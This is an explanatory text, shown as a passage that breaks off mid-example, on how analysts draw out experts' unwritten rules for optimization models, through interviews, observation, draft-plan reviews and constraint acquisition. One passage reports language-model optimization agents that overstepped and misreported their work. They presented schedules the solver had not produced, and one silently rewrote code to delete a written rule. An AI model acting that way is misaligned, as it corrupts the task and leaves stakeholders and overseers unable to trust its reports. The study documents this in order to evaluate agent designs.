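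Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for eliciting the knowledge and judgements behind skilled work. Papers on it often repeat that experts leave out about 70 per cent of what they know when they describe a task. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022) reviewed 80 clinical studies in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*. They put the omission at "up to 70%" of the components and decision steps, and cite research on how surgeons teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the throat that lets a patient breathe. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching that procedure, then interviewed them to see how much the lessons had left out. Three surgeons teaching one procedure are weak evidence for a general rule about experts.

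Other measurements are much lower. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats the 70 per cent figure, but also reports an assessment of surgical teaching in which experts prompted by cognitive task analysis described 22 per cent more steps than experts teaching unprompted. The unprompted experts therefore left out roughly 18 per cent of the steps the prompted ones described.

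The 70 per cent in the neonatal article refers to the analytical and critical decisions in a task, while the 22 per cent refers to all the steps. Surgeons may well remember to mention the incision but forget to say what would make them choose a different one. If so, the higher figure is more worrying for someone building a formulation, because unwritten constraints tend to affect decisions. Both figures are measured against the fuller interview, so they exclude anything the experts omitted both times.

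### Why experts leave rules out

The reasons for silence call for different techniques.

| Why the expert does not mention the rule | What tends to bring it out |
|---|---|
| The skill has become automatic | Watching the work, or going through a past case in detail |
| The expert assumes that everybody knows | Following up vague phrases, or sending an interviewer from outside the field |
| Nothing has triggered the rule lately | Prompts by category, past difficult cases, and asking how a plan could fail |
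| The rule is awkward to admit | A private conversation, questions about what people generally do, and a second witness |

For most experts, the first thing to try is a better question. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had students list what mattered in choosing a poster, showed them how much they had missed, and asked why. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49 per cent said they had thought too narrowly, 36 per cent said they had not thought hard enough, and only 6 per cent said they could not put their considerations into words. People are unreliable about why they overlook things, and choosing a poster doesn't take long practice, so the share of rules that are hard to put into words is presumably higher among ship inspectors. But the result fits rules like the motor in every machine or the limit on salt, which were easy to state.

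The remedies for awkward rules are common sense, and none of these researchers tested them. But experts do sometimes withhold knowledge deliberately. *Unknown knowns* lists this as one of its four causes, and Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012), in *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, quote an experienced analyst who avoided sharing knowledge even with teammates, because it had been hard to gain and gave a competitive edge. A dispatcher who hears that the interview will be used for an automatic scheduler has at least as good a reason to withhold something.

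### Asking a second time

The interviewer should first let the expert list the rules without help, and then ask again. The wording of the second request makes a large difference. In the biggest of three experiments by Bond and colleagues, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 considerations for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests to extend the list. Those who were told only to review it and add anything they had missed added an average of 0.55 items, and four out of five added nothing. Others first read a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little thought. They added an average of 2.8 items.

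Setting a target helped further. Students who read the warning and were asked for at least three more items added 3.1, those asked for six added 3.9, and those asked for nine added 4.9. The students rated the added items as highly as the original ones. Bond and colleagues suggest asking people to double their first list. Doing this with constraints carries a risk that did not arise in the experiment, because a nurse manager pressed for nine more rules may present habits and preferences as rules until no feasible plan is left.

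The other standard aid is to prompt people with categories. This ought to help because people who think of one item tend to go on to similar ones and never reach the other kinds. Bond and colleagues sorted the items from their 2008 studies into four categories. Students in the first study had produced 2.6 items in their best category and 0.6 in their worst, where an even spread would have given 1.8 and 1.4 respectively.

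Categories helped when people saw them on a second attempt. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 considerations, then added 4.5 more after seeing headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". In a second experiment, with 158 MBA students, some had the categories from the start. They wrote longer lists than students with a blank page (12.7 items compared with 9.2), but both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 missed items on the master list. The students with categories had apparently split the same ideas more finely. In the internship experiment, adding categories to the warning raised the gain from 2.8 items to 3.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the second attempt and the belief that something is missing, though adding categories at that stage takes no extra effort.

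Seeing four sample items made students in the second experiment miss about three more items (10.8 in all) than students who saw none, probably because the samples kept them thinking about similar things. An interviewer who opens with "you know, rules like rest periods and maximum hours" may get a list of rules about hours.

Even the successful methods left large gaps. The doctoral students eventually ticked about 22 considerations as relevant on the master list. Their first lists had covered 9.6 of these and the category page helped them recover another 2.9, so they recognised more than nine only when they saw the master list. Nobody has a master list of an operation's unwritten rules, and the nearest substitute is to combine several people's lists. Bond and colleagues advise having each person work alone before any discussion, because hearing other people's ideas tends to displace one's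 own. In the meeting that follows, each person in turn contributes one item.

### Difficult days and imagined failures

Many experts find it easier to talk about a particular day than to list their rules, so the critical decision method starts with a real incident in which the expert's judgement made a difference. The interviewer and the expert go through it several times. On the first pass the expert tells the story, and on the second they establish the order of events. The interviewer then stops at each decision to ask what the expert noticed, what the alternatives were and what a newcomer would have done wrong. On the last pass the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what the expert would have done if the second truck had been available. An answer like "I would never have sent that one up there" needs little rewording to become a written constraint.

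Swaby and colleagues reviewed 80 studies, 37 of which used the method, either alone or in combination with others. They also classified the events that researchers had asked about: 64 studies dealt with routine events, 13 with challenging ones and only three with rare events or anomalies. Focusing on routine events is reasonable for writing a training course, but less suitable for protecting an optimizer, which can reach unusual situations even on an ordinary day. For example, an expert describing a normal week will not mention a rule about what to do when two drivers are ill in the same week.

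Experts also tend to remember incidents that turned out badly or dramatically, and to remember them as neater than they were. If somebody quietly prevented an incident, there is no story to tell. Asking experts how things could fail in the future reveals some of what their stories leave out. Requirements engineers call the systematic version obstacle analysis. They take a goal, such as "every patient on the list has surgery today", suppose that it has not been met, and list the conditions that could have caused this. They then ask what could have caused each condition, until they reach something that a rule could prevent. For instance, a patient might miss surgery because intensive care has no free bed, which could happen because two major operations were scheduled for the same morning. A rule could limit major operations to one per morning.

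Surgeons use similar prompts. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends taking experts through an operation and asking, at each step, about errors they have made or seen and instances of ineffective performance. It also recommends asking about common reasons to operate again. No experiment like those of Bond and colleagues seems to have counted how many extra rules such questions bring out, so the case for them rests on the reasoning that a constraint exists to prevent something, which is often easier to name than the constraint itself.

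### Phrases with two meanings

A careful listener can notice where experts reveal more than they intend to. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, by Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, reports on 34 practice interviews in which Ferrari played the analyst and 18 people described software they would like to have. Eleven were specialists in fields such as medicine, statistics and mechanical engineering, and seven were software engineers. The researchers collected 232 phrases that Ferrari had found ambiguous. He could not interpret some of them, and others clashed with what he thought he knew.

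By following up on these phrases, Ferrari repeatedly learned things the speakers had not thought to say. An art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings using pictures from specialist archives. Ferrari asked which file format the pictures were in, and learned that many of the interesting ones existed only on paper. A physician said the problem was unnecessary referrals to dermatologists, but later complained that general practitioners prescribed an antihistamine when the patient needed an antibiotic. When Ferrari pointed out that these were different problems, the physician hesitated for ten seconds and then changed the main objective to recognising severe disease. A mechanical engineer said the regulations required quotations from every seller of a component. Ferrari doubted that anyone could do this, and the engineer turned out not to know what the regulations required. No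 interview technique could have elicited the rule from him, so the next step was to find the regulations.

Ferrari and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the ambiguities in their interviews with specialists brought out something unstated about the field, and only 4 per cent led to no new knowledge. They warn against treating these figures as validation because they conducted the interviews, devised the categories and sorted the ambiguities themselves.

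Ambiguities are dangerous when nobody notices them. One woman wanted an automatic baby swing with "something that can change" in its movement. Ferrari assumed she meant the speed and didn't ask. Much later, when they were discussing the controls, it turned out that she meant the direction. Ferrari and colleagues found that the best protection was for the analyst to summarise what the person had said in different words and let them object. With a scheduler, words such as "senior", "urgent", "available" and "normally" are worth checking this way every time. "Normally" is particularly useful because an expert who says it has an exception in mind.

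### An interviewer who does not know the field

The software engineer Daniel Berry found in a 1979 project that his ignorance of the customer's field had been an advantage. According to Faßold's *Requirements Engineering and Domain Knowledge*, Berry explained that experts make assumptions that none of them notices, and that may differ between them. An outsider has to ask about everything and so uncovers both the assumptions and the conflicts. Berry later recommended that every team include a "smart ignoramus" alongside at least one expert. A participant at a 1969 conference had already suggested giving software documentation to an intelligent ignoramus to find the holes in it, but had noted that such people lose their ignorance as they learn.

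Hadar and colleagues compared student interviewers who knew the field they were asking about with others who did not. In classroom simulations, the knowledgeable interviewers prepared an average of 2.6 questions specific to the field, compared with 1.7 for the others. With real customers the gap was wider, at 4.7 and 1.0 per team. The number of general questions did not differ reliably. When the students described the effects of knowing the field, they made 222 positive statements and 17 negative ones.

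This is weaker evidence against Berry than it seems, because the researchers counted the questions, not what the answers revealed. In the second year of simulations, all the knowledgeable interviewers asked about university registration and all the others about biomedical experiments, so some of the difference may have come from the topic. The students' opinions are also predictably biased, because someone who skips a question rarely finds out what the answer would have been. One student who did find out wrote, "I have basically decided the answer for the customer". When Hadar and colleagues asked five analysts with 8 to 16 years of experience about the possible harms, all five agreed that knowledge can fix an interviewer's point of view, and four agreed that it leads people to skip questions that seem trivial. One admitted to not always letting customers finish their sentences. In Faßold's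 survey of 77 colleagues, 92 per cent thought that knowing the field helped, but when asked for disadvantages, many mentioned a fixed viewpoint or missed information.

The two findings are compatible. A knowledgeable interviewer can ask what happens when the refrigerated truck is in the workshop, which an outsider would not know to ask, but an outsider will ask why that truck always goes first, which an insider thinks is obvious. An organisation that can interview the same expert twice should probably use one interviewer of each kind, and the outsider should do the interview before becoming familiar with the work.

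### Watching the work

DNV, which inspects and certifies ships, took more care than most over its new inspection software. Its developers held a three-day workshop with 50 of the surveyors who would use it, and tested designs with surveyors every two or three months. For *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues then conducted nine interviews and followed seven surveyors for more than 80 hours, crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers with them.

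The researchers found several things that the developers did not know. Surveyors were supposed to record defects in an application as they went, but they could do so only in short, unpredictable breaks, such as while the crew measured the gas in a tank, and the application required too many taps. So they took photographs or made notes by hand. A chat function meant for discussing hard problems captured only the easy ones, because surveyors preferred to telephone a colleague about anything complicated. Surveyors also depended on the goodwill of the captain and crew, who opened hatches and stopped maintenance work for them, and who settled the order of the day with them over coffee and a drawing of the ship. Surveyors regarded this as an informal part of the job and irrelevant to software. For a scheduler it would be a constraint, since a plan that fixes the order of inspections before the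 surveyor boards would fail on most ships.

In interviews, the surveyors had described a simpler and tidier job than the one they did. On board they explained things by pointing to what had just happened. One decided within minutes of boarding to check all the lights certified for explosive atmospheres, and called it a gut feeling that only years of experience could teach. The researchers were nevertheless able to list some of the cues that surveyors use, such as fresh paint, an untidy deck and signs of stress in the crew. Somebody who has watched a decision can ask about it while the reasons are still in view. (Language models can now also describe expertise from records of what experts did, although the records contain no coffee.)

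The visits required travel, protective equipment and the time of everyone who went. Sporsem and colleagues think a week in the field may well be worthwhile for a developer, but they do not estimate the cost of the visits or of the mistakes that earlier visits would have prevented. DNV helped fund the work. The comparison with interviewing is also uneven because the researchers interviewed only three surveyors. A longer series of interviews using past cases might have revealed some of the same things.

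Observation can miss rules that rarely apply. Eighty hours is about ten working days. If a rule comes into play on one day in fifty, and the days are independent, the chance that ten days of watching will miss it is 0.98 to the power of ten, or 82 per cent. Watching works well for habits that experts follow constantly and no longer notice, but an interviewer has to ask about rules that apply only in a heatwave or at the end of the financial year. People may also follow the official procedure more closely when they are being watched, which hides the awkward rules that depart from it.

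### A short interview about a ward roster

Suppose a hospital wants a solver to draw up one ward's roster with the least spending on overtime and agency staff. The written rules require three staff each night, each person's contracted hours, and 11 hours' rest between shifts. An interviewer talks to the nurse manager who has been making the roster by hand. The case is invented, but the interviewer's questions follow the procedures above.

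| Question | What the manager says | Rule for the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Most people leave out half their rules the first time. Can you find as many again? | She never puts two newly qualified nurses on the same night. | At most one newly qualified nurse per night |
| Is there anything to do with drugs or equipment? | Two registered nurses have to sign for certain drugs. | At least two registered nurses on every shift |
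| Tell me about the last night that went badly. | In February the only nurse trained on the ventilator left in an ambulance with a patient. | At least two ventilator-trained nurses per night |
| It is June and the new roster has failed. What happened? | The people who never complain got all the nights, and two of them resigned. | A limit on nights per person per month |
| You said there should be a senior nurse. Who counts as senior? | Anyone who has led a resuscitation, whatever their grade. | A list of names instead of a pay grade |
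| What is a handover? | The late shift stays until 21:30 to brief the night staff. | Count rest from 21:30 and not from 21:00 |
| What do managers on other wards do that isn't in the policy? | They separate people who have fallen out. So does she, in one case. | Two named nurses never on the same shift |

The handover question may matter most, and only an outsider would ask it. On paper the late shift ends at 21:00 and the early shift starts at 08:00, which gives exactly the required 11 hours of rest, so a solver will use that sequence whenever it saves money. But the handover cuts the nurse's rest to ten and a half hours, so each of those sequences breaks the hospital's own written rule. The manager never noticed because she dislikes giving anyone a late shift followed by an early one and rarely does so.

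The interviewer still needs to check the answers. When asked about exceptions, the manager says that nothing would justify one to the rule on drug signatures, but that the two nurses who have fallen out could work together at Christmas if there were no alternative. The signature rule is therefore a hard constraint, and keeping the two nurses apart is a soft one. The ventilator rule comes from a single bad night, which could have been a disruption of the kind the log-truck planners dealt with, so the interviewer should ask both the manager and someone on the night staff how often nurses leave with patients. The manager may also want the rule about the two nurses recorded without its reason.

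### When to stop

Of the rules of thumb analysts use for ending an interview, one of the more effective in a study by Pitts and Browne, cited by Hadar and colleagues, was to stop after covering every topic on a list the analyst had in mind beforehand. The list keeps the analyst from forgetting topics, but it can miss unwritten constraints that the analyst didn't think to include. The usual rule for a series of interviews is saturation, which means stopping when new interviews no longer add anything. Interviewers following the surgical framework use saturation as a guide and expect to interview more than 15 experts over three to six months.

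Interviewers can measure saturation by counting the items that only one expert mentions. At Seagate, three of the 39 objectives each came from only one of the twelve executives interviewed, so leaving out one executive at random would have lost a quarter of an objective on average. By that measure, a thirteenth interview would have added too little to justify an hour.

An interviewer can also use two experts' independent lists to estimate roughly how many rules both missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. If one expert names 20 rules, another names 25 and they have 10 in common, then the second expert found half of the first one's rules. If the second also found half of all the rules, the total is 50, and about 15 are missing because the two have named 35 between them. The estimate tends to be too low, because some rules are much easier to think of than others. On average, two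 Seagate executives named about 14 objectives each and had between five and six in common, which gives an estimate of about 35 in total, while all twelve executives together named 39.

Neither calculation can detect a rule that none of the experts would mention. People who trained in the same depot share assumptions, so twelve of them can omit the same rule as easily as one. This is a reason to include people who work with the plan in other roles, such as drivers, pharmacists or the night porter, before adding a fourth dispatcher.

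Some rules also go unmentioned because no expert has yet had occasion to form them, like Dantzig's limit on bouillon cubes. Planners who edit last week's plan only see plans close to it, so they have nothing to remember when asked about very different ones. Interviewers also can't deduce from the answers that their list of rules is complete, since any set of answers is consistent with the rules collected so far and also with those rules plus one more.

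When to stop interviewing depends more on whether new rules change the plan than on whether the list of rules is still growing. After each interview, the analyst can add the new rules and solve the problem again. At first, the plan will probably change every time. Once several interviews in a row, with people in different jobs, produce rules that leave the plan unchanged, further questions in the abstract are unlikely to be worthwhile, and it is time to show the experts the plan itself.

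## Showing experts draft plans and recording their objections

Spotting a broken rule is easier than listing rules from memory, just as the MBA students recognised far more items on a master list than they had written down. A draft plan that breaks an unstated rule can partly serve as a master list, and an optimizer is good at producing such plans. Whenever leaving out a rule raises the best possible score, the optimizer is certain to give the reader a plan that breaks that rule. A foreman who would never think to mention that machines need motors will mention it on seeing a schedule for three machines and no motors.

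### The loop

The procedure is simple enough to run with a solver and a notebook:

1. Solve the problem with the rules written so far.
2. Show the expert the plan in the form they normally use, such as a roster or a route sheet.
3. Write down each objection in the expert's own words, note which part of the plan it concerns, and ask what would go wrong if someone carried the plan out.
4. Turn the objection into a candidate rule and read it back to the expert.
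5. Add the rule, solve again and show the new plan.

Suppose the foreman looks at the plan for three machines and says, "There are no motors." A hurried analyst adds the rule "make at least one motor" and solves again. The next draft happens to be right, so the foreman accepts it and the session ends with the wrong rule in the formulation. A draft with doubled capacity limits would have exposed the mistake. Asking the foreman what would go wrong without motors would have revealed it sooner, because the answer is that a machine can't leave the factory without one.

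Under two conditions, the loop finds the best plan that obeys every rule, even if most of the rules remain unwritten. The expert must object to every draft that breaks a rule, and each candidate rule must exclude the draft that prompted it without excluding any acceptable plan. The solver's options then always include every acceptable plan, so each draft scores at least as well as the best of them. A draft that the expert accepts breaks no rule, so it is the best acceptable plan. If the number of possible plans is finite, the loop must end, because each round removes at least one. The expert never has to state a rule that no draft breaks, which takes much less effort than an interview. But the guarantee covers only the prices, capacities and demand used in the drafts, and real experts miss some violations.

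### Students looking for flats

Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, studied a version of this loop for people choosing from a catalogue. In example-critiquing, a program shows a few options, the user criticises them, and the program uses the criticism to choose what to show next. Their example is a student who needs somewhere to live:

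| Flat | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

Suppose someone looking for a flat says only that she wants a low rent, though she would also like an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university. Flat 4 would suit her best. A program that responds only to her latest criticism can keep returning to flats she has already rejected. It shows her flat 1, and she objects to the furniture. It then shows her flat 3, which is too far away, flat 7, which is too expensive, and flat 3 again. A program that stores every criticism reaches flat 4 after two criticisms. An analyst who repairs each draft by hand without adding the objection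 to the formulation can also end up returning to a plan the expert has already rejected.

Viappiani and colleagues assume that people volunteer a preference only when they expect it to change what they are offered. So the options shown have to differ in the relevant respect, and those the preference favours have to be realistic choices that are not already at the top of the list. A useful extra example is therefore one that would become the best option if the person stated one more preference. The program estimates the chance of this for each flat by considering every attribute the student has not mentioned. Flat 4 scores 0.49 and flat 3 scores 0.45. Flat 6 is the closest to the university but scores only 0.03, because it is expensive and furnished. Flat 5 differs from flat 1 in every column but scores zero, because cheaper flats offer each of those differences.

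The researchers tested this on a real housing service for students. In the winter of 2004–05, 63 active users saw either the six best matches or three matches plus three suggestions chosen by this method. Users who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences after their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for those who saw only matches, in about the same number of rounds.

A supervised study of 40 students tested whether suggestions helped them choose better. Each student searched once with suggestions and once without, then went through all 100 listings to find the flat they preferred. Students who began without suggestions had found that flat 45 per cent of the time, rising to 80 per cent after they searched again with suggestions. Students who began with suggestions had found it 72 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent after a second search without them. Practice alone therefore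 doesn't seem to explain the first group's improvement, though the second group had less room to improve. The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first searches, 45 and 72 per cent, but each group had only about 20 people.

Unlike a student choosing a flat, who has preferences, a dispatcher is enforcing rules. Viappiani and colleagues also recommend their method mainly for people who don't know the field and for decisions involving low to medium sums. They expect more formal questioning to work better when the decision is very important and people understand their own preferences. A dispatcher knows the depot very well but is as new to a solver's strange plans as the student is to the housing market, so the method may suit draft plans better than that advice implies.

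### Several plans instead of one

A single draft can reveal only the rules it breaks. In the late 1970s, the engineer Downey Brill proposed having the model produce several plans that all score well but differ greatly. Because models omit important matters, he argues in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), the best plan in practice may be one the model ranks as inferior, as it is in the motor factory.

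The approach became known as modeling to generate alternatives. In *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981) explain that people can apply knowledge the model lacks only if they see plans that visibly differ in the respects that knowledge concerns. A nurse manager who sees five rosters with the same team on Friday night has no reason to mention that two other nurses can't work together. Hopkins and colleagues want a small set of plans because an analyst can cope with only a few.

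Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, describe the original technique, called Hop, Skip and Jump. The analyst first finds the cheapest plan and decides how much extra cost would be tolerable, say 10 per cent. The solver then looks for a plan that uses as little as possible of whatever the first plan used, while obeying all the original constraints and staying within the cost limit. Each later run does the same for everything used in any earlier plan, until the analyst has enough plans or the solver finds nothing new.

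On the motor problem, the technique works on the first attempt. The original optimal plan makes only machines, so the solver now has to minimise the number of machines while keeping the score at 13.5 or more, within 10 per cent of the original 15. The result is two motors and two machines, the plan that the factory can use. A foreman who sees the two plans side by side is very unlikely to miss that only the new one includes motors.

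With a tolerance of 5 per cent, however, the score must be at least 14.25, and only the plan with no motors reaches it. If obeying a missing rule lowers the score by more than the tolerance, every alternative will break the rule. The expert may still object, but will have no usable plan to point to. Chang and colleagues tried both tolerances when they planned a wastewater system. A generous tolerance is easiest to justify when the data are poor. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness of Mixed Integer DC Optimal Power* (2025), which is about electricity networks, points out that nearly optimal plans can differ in cost by much less than the uncertainty in the problem.

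Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, report experimental evidence that people decide better with a few different plans than with a set of similar ones, such as those an analyst gets by varying the inputs slightly. Better decisions don't necessarily mean that experts state more of their rules, and a plan can differ from the others and still be useless. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) similarly warns that exploring nearly optimal plans does not by itself ensure that they reflect what stakeholders care about.

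One response is to let people's choices steer the search. In *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024) generated 260 designs for a carbon-neutral Portuguese energy system, all within 10 per cent of the lowest cost. Stakeholders pick their favourites, and the software identifies features in which a favourite differs from the average design by more than 15 per cent, then searches for more designs with those features. Stakeholders don't have to give reasons, which is convenient for reaching agreement but leaves a poor record of their rules, since people might choose a design with a lot of offshore wind because it reduces energy imports or because it keeps turbines off the hills. The only test so far used five assumed preferences in place of people.

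### Conversations with simulated stakeholders

Language models can now present draft plans in conversation, take objections in plain words and change the formulation themselves. Drossman and colleagues tested this on a reduced version of San Francisco's school timetable. Each of ten schools had to start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 59,049 schedules. The stakeholders were also language models, playing parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators.

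Each stakeholder had a hidden scoring table covering the start time of one school, the number of students starting at the busiest time, and the average change from current times. One parent, for example, gave 0.252 to a 7:50 start at the Ortega preschool, 0.416 to an average change of less than 11.5 minutes, and 0.332 to a peak of fewer than 2,500 students. The best achievable total was 0.748, which meant giving up the early start, so an agent that simply granted the parent's wish for one could not have found the best schedule.

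The researchers built 109 such tables and combined each with two ways of speaking, vague and precise, and two kinds of feedback on each schedule. Some stakeholders learned only whether a schedule was the best possible for them, while others learned which of their wishes it met. Each of the resulting 436 stakeholders talked to eight versions of the optimization agent, for a total of 3,488 conversations.

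With the best agent design, stakeholders found their best schedule in 65.1 per cent of conversations. When they could send only one message and get one reply, they found it 16.7 per cent of the time, or 26.3 per cent when the researchers told them to share everything in that message. Part of the gap comes from having more attempts, because conversations averaged between six and seven turns and the researchers counted the best schedule found at any point. But seeing several schedules is also supposed to draw out constraints, because a stakeholder who asks for a later start may not mention crowding until they see a schedule that makes it worse.

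Stakeholders who spoke vaguely succeeded 44 per cent of the time when they learned only whether a schedule was ideal, and 70 per cent of the time when they learned which of their wishes it met. For those who spoke precisely, the rate rose only from 71 to 76 per cent. When someone talks in generalities, it is therefore better to go through the plan with them part by part than to record only a verdict on the whole.

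The four agent designs differed in how much structure the researchers supplied:

| Agent design | Found the best schedule | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| With a description of the problem and a basic formulation | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| With solver output turned into a readable timetable | 54.8% | 6.1 |
| With four fixed tools instead of free-form code | 65.1% | 6.5 |

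The plain chatbot often tried schedules one at a time instead of optimizing. Agents that had to read raw solver output sometimes misread it and presented a schedule the solver had not produced, so the stakeholder was objecting to the wrong plan. Agents that wrote their own code could damage the formulation without anyone noticing. In one conversation, the principal of Everett Middle School asked for a 9:30 start and a more even spread of students. The agent offered to see what would happen if some schools had no start time, and the principal agreed. The agent then rewrote the code so that a preschool no longer needed a start time, which deleted a written rule in a process meant to add missing ones.

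The fixed tools prevented this. They let the agent require or forbid a start time for a school, change the weight of an objective, cap an objective, or remove a constraint it had added earlier. They also limit what the agent can learn. For example, the agent cannot use any of the four to directly express the real San Francisco requirement that neighbouring schools finish together for teacher training. An agent with fixed tools needs a way to pass on objections it cannot encode, or it is likely to turn them into the nearest thing its tools allow.

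Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. With GPT-5, the plain chatbot's success rate rose to 44.7 per cent while the agent with tools stayed about level at 63.3 per cent, so newer models may need less of this structure.

Simulated stakeholders are useful for comparing agents, because every agent can face the same stakeholders and the researchers know the right answer for each of them. The whole study cost $800 in model usage. Its results are much weaker evidence about finding unwritten constraints, because every stakeholder started with a complete table of its own wishes. The 65 per cent therefore measures how well an agent can extract preferences that somebody already holds in full. The wishes all concerned quantities already in the basic formulation, so no stakeholder had a rule about something it left out, such as a crossing guard who covers two schools. The stakeholders could also check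 any schedule against their tables, whereas a dispatcher may look straight at a bad route and not see the problem. GPT-4.1 also played both sides in the main experiments, so the two may have understood each other better than a principal and a chatbot would.

### Asking "why not my plan?"

Experts often object to a plan by proposing an alternative. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds the user's proposal to the optimization problem as a constraint and solves it again. In one example, a user asks why the plan includes neither a steam boiler nor a furnace. The system requires at least one of them and reports that the lowest cost would rise from $673,000 to $1.329 million.

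The analyst can use the answer to look for a missing rule. If the engineer still wants the boiler after seeing the price, the analyst can ask what the extra $656,000 would buy. The engineer might cite a rule about backup heat, or might say that the plant has always had a boiler. In the motor factory, the foreman would ask why the plan is not two motors and two machines, and learn that no constraint forbids it but that it scores 14 instead of 15. The analyst then knows that the disagreement is about what is wrong with the plan that scores 15.

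*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing a system that gives reasons. The system turns the user's question into a constraint and checks whether any plan can satisfy it without scoring worse than the recommended one. If none can, it finds a smallest set of conflicting constraints, meaning that removing any one of them would end the conflict. It arranges these as a graph of reasons, which a language model puts into words. One application plans university degrees, so a student might learn that a finance course is missing because it is optional and teaches nothing required for the job the student wants. With the graph, the language model gave more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors than it did alone. Without such help, a model may say that the user's alternative is impossible when it isn't, which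 could lead an expert to drop a valid objection.

A correct explanation can have the same effect. Both systems explain the existing formulation, so all their reasons come from rules somebody has already written. The foreman would be told, correctly, that machines are worth more than motors. A confident foreman would notice that the explanation leaves out what machines are made of, but a less confident one might assume the computer had accounted for it. It is safer to record the objection before showing the explanation, and to keep it on the list until the expert can say why it no longer applies.

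The same techniques help when the candidate rules conflict and no plan satisfies them all. Chen and colleagues have the solver calculate the smallest changes that would make a plan possible again, such as 50 more units of capacity at one plant. An expert who sees that two of their rules cannot both hold will often remember an exception to one of them.

### How the loop fails

The first draft can narrow what experts think about. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of a shopper who asks for a cheap laptop, sees only models that weigh about three kilograms, and never thinks to ask for a lighter one. Planners who have seen one draft may similarly spend the session repairing it. The best protection is to collect each expert's own list before showing any plans, then to show different experts different plans first. Hop, Skip and Jump can generate these plans, as can a method tested by Chang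 and colleagues, in which the solver maximises a random selection of the decision variables within the same cost limit.

Experts also object to symptoms. The student who wants an unfurnished flat may say that she wants an apartment, because apartments are usually unfurnished, and this shifts the recommendation from flat 4 to flat 3 or even flat 7. Dantzig made the same kind of mistake when he limited bran and got two pounds of molasses. An analyst can test a candidate rule with two more plans, one that obeys the rule but may still have the underlying fault, and one that breaks the rule but seems to avoid the fault. If the expert rejects the first or accepts the second, the rule needs rewording. (Algorithms can choose such test cases systematically.)

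Fatigue is harder to detect, because a tired expert and a satisfied one both say the plan is fine. Users of the online housing service went through only about three rounds. Even the simulated stakeholders settled for less than the best schedule in roughly a third of conversations with the best agent, well before the 20-turn limit, although the sample instructions that Drossman and colleagues publish forbid this. Analysts can save experts' attention by checking each draft against the rules already recorded and marking what has changed since the previous draft. They can also include a plan that breaks a known rule. If the expert accepts it, the analysts should stop for the day and recheck the last few plans the expert approved.

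Reviewing draft plans is most likely to miss rules about rare events. No plan for an ordinary day breaks a rule about heatwaves, so nobody has a reason to mention it. Reviewing more daily plans uncovers such rules as slowly as watching more days of work. The analyst can find them much faster by deliberately changing the inputs and showing experts the plan for a day when two drivers are ill, the main road is closed or demand has doubled. Changing the prices also helps, because the plan may break a missing rule only at certain prices. The analyst still has to think of the unusual days, and past incidents are the obvious source. An expert who has never worked through such a day can only guess at the rule, so the analyst should record whether an objection comes from experience.

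## Letting an algorithm choose the questions

An analyst who reviews draft plans with an expert has to guess each rule and think of plans that would test the guess. In constraint acquisition, an algorithm does both, and the expert only says whether each example is acceptable. This suits experts who can recognise a bad plan but can't say which rule it breaks.

### The procedure

The analyst first supplies a language, which is a list of the relations that a rule may use, such as "in different slots" or "no later than". Applying every relation to every pair or group of variables produces the candidate rules. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

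1. Generate an example that obeys the rules learned so far but breaks at least one remaining candidate.
2. Ask the expert whether the example is acceptable.
3. After a yes, delete every candidate that the example breaks, because the expert would have objected if any of them were a real rule.
4. After a no, find a rule that the example breaks and add it to the learned rules.

The session ends when no such example exists, since any remaining candidates then follow from the learned rules.

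Step 4 is the difficult one, because a rejected plan may break hundreds of candidate rules at once. Methods that show only complete plans can need a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of variables. QuAcq, the algorithm that Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Constraint Acquisition via Partial Queries*, avoids this by asking about parts of a plan. It removes about half the variables from the rejected plan and asks again. If the expert still objects, the remaining part contains a whole broken rule; otherwise, the removed part contains at least one of the variables involved. The algorithm keeps dividing until it has exactly the variables of one broken rule, then tries other values for them to find which relation the rule uses.

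An expert who says yes to part of a plan is confirming only that this part breaks no rule, not that the rest of the day would fit around it. An analyst should explain this to the expert before starting.

### A timetable with twelve candidates

Suppose a hospital has four operating theatres and four operations to start in slots 1 to 4. One operation repairs an ankle, one repairs a wrist, one removes a kidney from a living donor, and one gives the kidney to its recipient. The theatre manager follows two unwritten rules. The ankle and wrist operations must have different slots because they need the same X-ray machine, and the donor's operation must start no later than the recipient's.

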